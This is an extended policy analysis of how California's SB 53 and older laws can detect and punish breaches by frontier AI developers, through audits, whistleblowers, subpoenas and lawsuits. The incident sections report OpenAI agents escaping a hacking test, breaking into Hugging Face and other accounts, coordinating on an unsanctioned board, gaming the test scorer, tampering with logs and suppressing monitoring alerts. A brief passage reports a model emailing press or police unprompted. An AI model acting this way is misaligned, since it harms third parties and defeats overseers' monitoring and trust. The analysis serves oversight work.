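An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required auditors to check, starting in 2030, whether large developers followed their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give what the California State Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Legislators later dropped this requirement. They also cut the maximum fine by 90%, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that does require audits.

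How much an audit reveals depends on the standard the auditor applies. Gallagher argues that an auditor checking Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find it compliant, because the framework is easy to pass. Financial auditors face less of this problem because an independent board, overseen by the SEC, writes American accounting standards. But even under a weak framework, an auditor could find out whether the company kept any promise to review a model before wide internal use, which no outsider can do now.

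Companies could also do some of this work themselves. Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit team that examines the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. An audit of a model goes out of date quickly as the model and the ways of attacking it change. Governance audits, which would cover the skipped committee meeting, cost less and stay valid for longer.

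Internal auditors know the company well and can return often, which suits models that change weekly. But they work for the company, and their reports go to its board. A regulator would benefit only if the law gave it access to the reports or if an officer had to rely on them when signing a certificate. Gomez and colleagues also consider a mixed arrangement, in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists.

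### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor may see

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for the company. Companies still pay for their audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the act gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

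Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions.

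A state could copy this by charging large developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder with so few developers to audit and so few qualified firms. A model's tendency to deceive is also harder to measure again than pollution, but the second check would work well for simple facts, such as the date on which a model passed 200 users.

METR relies on donations, so the companies it reviews do not pay it. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 for risk assessments and other research (METR). But it reviews companies that agree to let it in, and an evaluator that needs a company's permission may hesitate to offend that company. A legal duty to admit an auditor would remove that dependence, provided the company could not replace an auditor it disliked.

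Auditors can work with less access than developers fear. Gomez and colleagues sort the material into four kinds: documents about the company's structure, internal reports and procedures, interviews and incident records, and technical material such as code and logs. To check the skipped review, an auditor needs the framework, the committee's minutes, a few interviews and the access log. The auditor doesn't need model weights or training methods, the secrets a rival would most want.

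Auditors need deep technical access to answer harder questions, such as whether a model has long-range autonomy, and the results may be too sensitive to publish. The law could then require a full report for the state and a redacted one for the public. SB 53 already exempts the internal-use summaries from public-records requests, so California has a precedent for keeping the full report confidential. Companies write those summaries themselves, so an auditor's report would give state officials an outside account of a company's conduct.

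## Reliance on whistleblowers

SB 53 requires no outside audit, so when a breach leaves no trace outside the company, the state will probably learn of it only from an insider. Customers, researchers and journalists can also report problems with a released product, but an insider may be the only source on internal use. If an employee reports that 3,000 engineers got a new model before the safety committee had met, the Attorney General knows which logs and minutes to subpoena.

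Four things have to be true before such a report arrives:

1. Someone sees the conduct. All 3,000 engineers know that they have a new model.
2. That person knows it is a breach. Few engineers will have read the framework closely enough to know about the 200-user limit, and fewer still will know whether the committee met.
3. She has a safe channel, meaning someone with authority whom she can tell without losing her job.
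4. She expects action. Few people will risk a career to send a report that nobody investigates.

In this case the best witness might be the committee's secretary, who received the same announcement as everyone else but also knows the committee's calendar. An engineer who assumes the review took place has nothing to report.

### Who SB 53 protects, and for what

SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that protects covered employees, defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical ...". A frontier developer may not punish these employees for a protected disclosure, or use a policy or contract to prevent one. To be protected, employees must have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows either a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They may report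 it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

Other employees rely on an older section of the Labor Code, which protects anyone on staff who reports a violation of law to a government agency or a superior. Because a developer that breaks its own framework now violates SB 53, an ordinary engineer could report the skipped review with legal protection. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis by LawAI, describes this wider range of reportable problems as the law's major success.

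An ordinary engineer has no such protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, so a developer that promises little in its framework reduces what most of its staff can safely report. Covered employees can safely report such a danger only if it meets the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify.

It is also unclear which employees are covered. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of model weights that leads to a loss of property, so LawAI thinks coverage might extend to everyone who works on information security. But a court could limit coverage to the safety team, or to the few members of that team who deal with catastrophic risk. An employee might not learn whether she was covered until after the company had fired her.

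Legislators removed protection for contractors during drafting, a change that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among those made to address opponents' concerns. Another version of the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis, had protected any "employee", not just those in the narrower category. Developers often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations, so the change excludes some of the most likely witnesses. LawAI says a contractor who had worked full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that she was really an employee.

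Large developers must also give covered employees an internal process for reporting anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors quarterly, excluding any who are accused in the report. This could work well if senior management did not know about the skipped review. However, the Act does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the author, and a report about a ten-member committee may reveal who she is. She also needs only good faith to use the internal process, but would need reasonable cause to win a retaliation case if the company identified her.

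If she sues, she first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant temporary relief, which might keep her in her job, and must consider the effect on other covered employees considering speaking up. An appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which LawAI calls meagre compared with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53.

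What happens after a report is less certain. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. It also criticises the state's channels for not guaranteeing confidentiality, which is slightly too strong, because covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing hotline, and California law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports each year, which may show whether anyone uses the channel.

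SB 53 does not expressly protect employees who go public. David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, published an essay in October 2026 criticising the company's culture, according to iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Such an essay can prompt an investigation, but a current employee who wrote one could not count on the Act to protect her from being fired.

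### New York, the EU and Congress

| | California | New York | EU | Federal bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers | People who develop or deploy AI |
| What | Violations of law; covered employees can also report catastrophic danger | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Breaches of the AI Act | AI violations and security vulnerabilities |
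| To whom | Public agencies or a superior | A supervisor, then a public body | The AI Office | Congress, the Justice Department or a superior |
| Remedies for retaliation | Court orders, damages and legal fees | Reinstatement and lost pay; punitive damages if wilful | Protection under the Whistleblower Directive | Reinstatement and double back pay |

Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act protected whistleblowers, but the final law does not (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). The amended text leaves rights under other laws intact (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, reproduced in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2025), provides much of the missing protection. It is broader than California's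 law in two relevant ways, since it protects individual contractors and lets any employee report a serious danger to the public, with no threshold of 50 victims.

Its main drawback is that an employee normally has to report the problem to a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to correct it before going to a public body. The company could use that time to hold the missing review. The employee can skip this step if she reasonably believes the supervisor would conceal the evidence, or already knows about the problem and won't act. The second exception might well apply here, because the head of research ordered the rollout and so knew about it.

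The European Commission opened a reporting channel for the AI Act at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts documents as well as written reports, and its secure inbox lets officials ask anonymous whistleblowers further questions. These questions are useful for internal breaches because a first message may leave out the date or the name of the model. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), legal protection against retaliation would start on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

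An engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but EU law would do little to protect her if her American employer fired her for it. SB 53 protects reports to federal authorities but not to foreign ones. It is also unsettled whether the AI Act covers a model that the company never releases.

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It went to the health, education, labour and pensions committee and was still there in June 2026 (LegisLetter's *S. 1792*). Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

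### Evidence from corporate fraud

Researchers know much more about whistleblowers in accounting than in AI. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees were the largest single group, with 17% of detections by people outside management, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. But more than four-fifths of these detections came from others, such as journalists, analysts, industry regulators and investors betting against the company's shares, who mostly worked from published accounts and market data. There is no equivalent of these sources for internal AI use.

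The sample also includes only frauds that someone discovered. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated that normally only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which collapsed in 2002. Those companies had to hire new auditors, who had a strong incentive to expose old problems.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In healthcare, where the government is often the victim, the False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the 2010 study and 14% of those in other industries. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, since healthcare also differs from other industries in other respects. The economists found no evidence that rewards led to more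 frivolous suits.

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies for which such rewards were new with companies already covered by similar state laws. They estimated that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% in the first group relative to the second. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, found larger penalties and longer prison sentences in cases with a whistleblower. That may be because whistleblowers are more common in serious cases, although the study tried to account for this.

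Employees who speak up often suffer for it. Among the employees whom Dyck, Morse and Zingales could identify by name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers filed more safety complaints with the government when American states made unemployment benefits more generous, which reduced the financial loss from being fired. Legal protection should help for the same reason, but fired employees lose their salaries immediately and receive compensation only after a lawsuit.

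### Small teams, shares and confidentiality agreements

Some of this evidence applies even more strongly to frontier developers. An accounting fraud may involve dozens of people in several offices, while a decision to skip a risk review may involve ten people who all know one another. Rewards would also need a different design. The maximum fine for a breach of SB 53 is $1 million, so a scheme with the SEC's threshold would pay nothing, and 30% of that fine would be only $300,000. An engineer who forfeited $4 million in shares because the company dismissed her for reporting would still lose heavily.

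Owning shares can discourage employees from reporting even when nobody threatens them. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misstating their accounts. Among those companies, the ones that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations. AI developers give staff shares mainly to recruit them, but the shares may similarly discourage potential whistleblowers.

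Confidentiality agreements can also keep employees from speaking. In May 2024, Vox reported that former OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lasting promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. His refusal suggests that some people in this industry will speak despite great personal losses, but a regulator shouldn't rely on that. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites such agreements as a reason for the federal bill. SB 53 now prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but an agreement can still deter someone who doesn't know that part of it is unenforceable.

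A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. They say it punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Korbak had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three critics of the company. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

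Outside evaluators are not on SB 53's list of protected recipients. If a researcher told an evaluator that the company had skipped a review, the Act would not protect that conversation, even though the evaluator might understand the problem better than any official. If she had also told a manager, the Act could protect her, and the company would have to prove that its real reason for dismissing her was the conversation with the evaluator. Adding accredited evaluators to the list would close this gap.

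### Alabama's request for the names of people who raised concerns

An investigator can also ask a company to name the people who complained. Alabama did this after the Hugging Face break-in, in a consumer-protection subpoena issued to OpenAI on 20 August 2026 with a deadline of 14 September (The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*). Request 8 in the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation* (2026) orders OpenAI to name all staff, officers and agents who have ever complained or voiced a concern about "the safety or security of any model testing".

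The request has no time limit and covers tests unconnected with the break-in. For each person, OpenAI must give a name, home or business address, telephone number and email address. Under Request 9, OpenAI must also produce all documents about the concerns. The subpoena requires OpenAI to add relevant information it obtains later, which could include the names of people who complain after reading about the subpoena.

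The list would help enforcement by leading investigators to people who might never contact a regulator themselves but would answer questions truthfully. If one of them had warned managers about the tests before July, the company would find it hard to argue that nobody foresaw the problem. Such a warning could also help show that reassuring public statements were misleading, which is the kind of conduct consumer-protection investigators look for.

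But OpenAI has to compile the list, so it would end up with a register of its internal critics, even if it had never kept one. Staff who learn that a written complaint can put their home address in a government file may raise their next concern in person, or keep it to themselves. OpenAI can answer that it doesn't know who wrote an anonymous report, but the subpoena requires a company without the answer to identify whoever has it, which might be an outside firm that runs its hotline.

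Safety researchers raise concerns about tests as part of their job. A complete answer to request 8 might therefore list most of the safety staff, which would make being on the list less embarrassing and the list less useful to investigators.

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, asking it to ensure that no staff suffered for protected whistleblowing. The Next Web argues that the letter and the subpoena work together. The letter helps, but it is only a request, and a promise not to retaliate may not reassure an employee whose manager has just seen her name.

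Request 8 seems likely to help this investigation but harm later ones. A narrower version could keep most of the benefit. Alabama could have asked for written concerns about the tests behind the break-in, with codes in place of names, and then requested the identities of the few people whose evidence mattered. An outside law firm could have held the key to the codes so that managers never saw it.

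### Fewer witnesses as AI agents do more of the work

Whistleblowing depends on people seeing what the company does. When engineers wrote the code and started the training runs, many of them would have noticed a new model doing something it should not. If AI agents do that work, perhaps only one manager and a few people who monitor the agents will know.

If each person who understands that a breach has occurred has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 87% with 100 such people (1 − 0.98^100) and about 10% with five. The 87% figure is probably too high, because real witnesses influence one another and each person in a large group may assume that someone else will report. Even so, going from 100 witnesses to five would meaningfully reduce the chance of a report.

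In an extreme case, the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion and told the FBI, according to the attorneys general's letter as reported by The Next Web. Whistleblower protections could not have produced an earlier warning from staff who did not know what the agents were doing.

The remaining witnesses would probably be people who read monitoring alerts and approve the agents' permissions. Their work fits SB 53's definition of a covered employee well, so the law should protect them. But if only four people can see an alert, reporting it anonymously does little to hide who made the report. A company could reduce this problem by giving more staff access to the alerts, including people outside the team that runs the agents.

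Agents might report breaches themselves. In tests published in May 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the press or law enforcement when it discovered apparent serious wrongdoing and its instructions encouraged bold action. A false accusation could do real damage, and in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. A law could instead require a company to let its agents report suspected breaches to an internal auditor or a regulator. The company would still train and instruct the agents, so officials would need a way to check that it had not taught them to keep quiet.

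## Investigations and lawsuits after an incident

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face announced it, so California could learn of the break-in without an insider. Officials can use a public incident to obtain material that no routine report contains.

After an incident, the company, an outside evaluator or an authority may investigate, using the records the event left to find out what happened, who knew and which safeguards failed. Investigative subpoenas come before any lawsuit, while discovery, the exchange of evidence between the two sides, begins after one is filed. In discovery, each side can demand the other's documents, send written questions that the other must answer under oath, and question witnesses in person. If a party in a California court ignores an order to hand over evidence, the judge can make it pay money or treat the disputed fact as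 proved.

Investigators and plaintiffs can subpoena the emails in which managers decided not to assess a risk, which a quarterly summary wouldn't include. In a lawsuit against the developer that gave 3,000 engineers an unreviewed model, lawyers could question the head of research under oath about things an access log can't show, such as whether he knew that the safety committee hadn't met.

### How the break-in became public

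OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped them and announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to Willison, it did not yet know at that point which model was responsible.

OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source of the attack on 21 July, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. It said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but also that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies' teams got in touch. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face shut the attack down days before OpenAI connected it with its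 own tests. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. These accounts could all be true if OpenAI's staff saw odd activity without realising where it led. An investigator would want to know when the first alert came and who read it.

More facts came out in instalments. On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement, disclosing that its models had also got into four accounts on other services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted this update with Hugging Face's 23-page report.

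In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI promised to centralise its incident response and improve its alerts. It also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This conclusion should help a plaintiff argue that the company could have prevented the attack.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at the company for six days, according to the opening of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that they worked without payment.

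Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used an unsanctioned message board. They spent days trying to trick the program that scored their test, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents took part in the attack. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so a lawyer using such transcripts as evidence will need a second record to check them against.

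METR learned much more than a regulator would from a routine filing, but on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI set the investigation period as 7 to 13 July, although California alleges that agents had escaped and misused other organisations' resources in the weeks before. The investigators could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

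The investigators also set out to explain how the agents behaved, not whether OpenAI had kept its promises about monitoring. A regulator could use their findings to decide which records to demand, but would need other evidence to prove a breach.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. Investigations are compulsory in American aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a crash. Parties to a damages suit cannot use the board's reports as evidence, which gives airlines and pilots less reason to hide mistakes. A similar body for AI could establish the causes of an incident without a company's invitation, and an attorney general could handle liability separately.

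### The letter and the subpoenas

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, but the letter did not legally require the company to do anything. Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena on 20 August, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*. It relies on the state's consumer-protection law, so Alabama did not need an AI statute to begin investigating.

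One of Alabama's 16 requests is for the names of staff who had raised concerns. Others cover the people involved in the tests, the safety measures in place and how OpenAI discovered the break-in. Alabama also requests documents about any other occasion on which an OpenAI model entered a computer without permission, which could reveal incidents that no victim has noticed.

The instructions may be as useful as the requests. If OpenAI no longer has a relevant document, it must describe the document and explain why it is missing. If someone destroyed it, OpenAI must say who did so, when, how and why. The people who compile the answer must supply an affidavit of compliance. With similar instructions, an investigator who found a gap in a safety committee's minutes could make a company explain it.

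California announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued 47 days later, on 16 November. In the complaint, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had answered the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, the state sued with very little evidence from inside the company, but suing gave it the right to discovery.

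### What OpenAI admits and what California alleges

| Point | Source | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test | Both companies | Established |
| OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards | OpenAI | Established |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Complaint, citing what OpenAI told investigators | Alleged admission |
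| OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents | Complaint | Alleged |
| OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes | Complaint | Alleged |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Complaint | Alleged |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Complaint | Alleged; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) attributes the figures of 80 and 27 to the complaint. In July, KQED wrote that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to mention it. Four months later, California had a figure for one company, OpenAI. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard of about a third of the cases.

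They may not count the same kind of event. An agent that opens a forbidden website and an agent that takes over a server could both count as a loss of control, and OpenAI may have announced only the cases it considered serious. On 28 July it reported "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials, and said its review so far had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Not disclosing the other 50 or so incidents would not in itself breach SB 53 unless any of them was a critical safety incident. The gap matters to the lawsuit if it shows that OpenAI's public statements were misleading.

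OpenAI objects to being singled out. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it takes misalignment seriously and will keep sharing information with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the allegations.

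### Whether SB 53 required a report

The enacted text of SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

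A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. But if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

KQED reports that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The break-in does fall outside the first three categories, because it injured nobody and the known damage, including access to five customer datasets, seems far below the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

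But KQED overlooks the fourth category, which requires no injury, and reads the exclusion too broadly. The exclusion applies only to that category and to evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI describes this evaluation as one that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. Nobody asked the models to escape the test or deceive the people running it.

OpenAI has a better defence under the rest of the fourth category, because a model can escape without deceiving anyone. Some agents tried to tamper with logs, but they did so to fool the program that scored the test, and that program may not count as the developer's "controls or monitoring". METR also found that agents rarely seemed to be trying to evade detection by people. KQED was therefore probably right to conclude that OpenAI had no duty to report, though a court could disagree.

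A later discovery may fit the fourth category better. According to Boone, the complaint mentions OpenAI's early October report that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did so deceptively during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Even a reportable incident might have stayed out of public view, because reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. An earlier draft of the bill put the Attorney General in charge of incident reporting, according to the California State Assembly analysis, so reports would have gone straight to the office that can investigate and sue.

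The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July that cites the break-in, would leave a wider gap than SB 53. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require reports of certain serious events only when they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exemption would cover the test OpenAI was running, while SB 53's exclusion does not.

### Why California relied on older laws

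Neither of the older laws cited on the first page of California's complaint depends on SB 53's list of incidents. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

The Unfair Competition Law also makes deception easier to prove, because the state must show that a statement was likely to mislead the public but need not show that the company knew it was false. SB 53's ban has a good-faith exception and covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with frameworks. A general assurance that test environments are secure might fall outside SB 53 but within the Unfair Competition Law.

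SB 53 provides for a fine, but under the older laws a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests models and, if the state gets everything it asks for, to pay penalties and give up profits.

The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This is the reasoning behind public nuisance law, which courts have long applied to hazards such as factory smoke. Courts disagree about extending it to products. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a public nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers. California's claim may be closer to traditional nuisance cases, because it concerns what OpenAI did with its own models rather than what customers did with something they bought. The state will still have to show a danger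 to many people, even though most of the known damage fell on one company.

Other plaintiffs have made similar choices. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June under a consumer-protection law and also alleged public nuisance. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Unlike California's Attorney General, private plaintiffs suing under that law must show that they lost money or property.

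California's complaint does not mention SB 53 in its opening paragraphs, but the state could still use a breach of the Act to prove unfair competition, because a business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. That failure would breach SB 53 if the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's binding framework, but this is uncertain, as it was in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

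The older laws are much less useful against the developer whose safety committee never met. A nuisance claim would be difficult because the model has harmed nobody. If the company has said nothing in public about its reviews, the state also has no misleading statement to cite. In that case, if the state learns that the company breached its framework, it can pursue only that breach, either under SB 53 itself or as an unlawful practice.

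### What can keep the evidence out of court

Investigations usually begin only after an outsider suffers or notices some harm, which is their main limit. But investigating one visible incident can expose others. California alleges that groups of OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own systems, which no customer would have seen. If the developer's unreviewed model damaged another firm's network in September, an investigator tracing the model's history could discover that the developer had not reviewed it in March.

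The records must last until investigators request them. If a company deleted detailed logs after 30 days, its logs for 7 to 13 July would have been gone by 12 August, eight days before Alabama issued its subpoena. OpenAI had reason to preserve evidence sooner, because the break-in was already public. But a company that skips a review in March and has no incident until September may have deleted the relevant logs in good faith.

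OpenAI kept an encrypted copy of the main model behind the break-in, so a court could in principle order an expert examination of it. If OpenAI had deleted the weights, nobody could test whether the model would behave the same way again.

A company can also withhold privileged material, which includes confidential legal advice and much of what lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. It may therefore have its lawyers hire the investigators after an incident, then claim that the findings are privileged. Courts don't always accept this claim. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the state can obtain an access log even if the company has sent a copy to its lawyers.

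Courts more often protect trade secrets by limiting who may see evidence than by withholding it from the other side. In a suit against California over a different law, xAI cited court orders that limited access to AI training data to "Attorneys' Eyes Only", according to PPC Land. Under such an order, the state's lawyers could use the evidence, but journalists, rival developers and safety researchers would learn little from it.

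Cases can also take many years. Santa Clara County, California, filed a public nuisance suit against lead paint manufacturers in 2000. The trial took place in 2013 and the companies settled in 2019. A case against an AI developer could move faster, and a judge can issue a temporary order while it continues. But even a final judgment on the July 2026 tests three years after the complaint would concern models that OpenAI had probably replaced long before.

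### Whether the prospect of discovery changes conduct

The possibility of a lawsuit can influence companies that are never sued. A head of research who knows that a lawyer may one day ask about an internal rollout has a reason to wait until a committee has reviewed the model. The company's own lawyers have a reason to insist on the review, because skipping it would look terrible after an accident. Nobody can tell in advance which model will cause an accident, so the caution should extend to all of them.

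The strength of this effect depends partly on how likely an incident is. If one unreviewed rollout in 50 leads to damage that an outsider notices, a manager who skips a single review has a 98% chance of never being asked for the minutes. A company that skips ten reviews has about an 18% chance of at least one such incident (1 − 0.98^10), so its directors have more reason to worry than any one manager does.

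The Hugging Face case is weak evidence on whether the threat of investigations and lawsuits changes developers' behavior. OpenAI announced better safeguards and an outside investigation before any state had issued a subpoena. It may have been preparing for lawsuits, but it also had customers to reassure and a serious security problem to fix. The threat of discovery had not prevented the break-in, even though OpenAI had published warnings about AI and cyberattacks for years.

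The prospect of discovery can also lead a company to keep fewer records. In the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company in 2024 for how far it went to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google's internal chats were deleted after 24 hours by default, and the company had encouraged staff to copy lawyers into sensitive messages. An AI developer could similarly avoid leaving records by discussing a rushed rollout only in person.

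SB 53 does not require developers to keep access logs or committee minutes. A law that did would make it riskier for a developer to go without them, because the missing records would themselves be a breach.

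## Penalties and whether they deter

A state that obtains the committee's minutes and wins in court has achieved little if the penalty costs the company less than the breach earned it. The economist Gary Becker set out the usual way to compare the two. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to get more from it than from any other use of their time and money. In its simplest form, a penalty deters a breach when

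p × F > G

Here p is the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers and proves the breach. F is the penalty and G is the company's gain from the breach. If a breach earns a company $10 million and the detection probability is 20%, only a penalty above $50 million deters it.

This simple version makes several assumptions, which frontier developers may not meet:

- The company is neutral about risk, so a 1% chance of losing $100 million bothers it exactly as much as a certain loss of $1 million.
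- It has a fair idea of the detection probability.
- Whoever decides on the breach also bears the penalty.
- The company can pay, the penalty is its only cost, and it keeps the gain even if a court punishes it.
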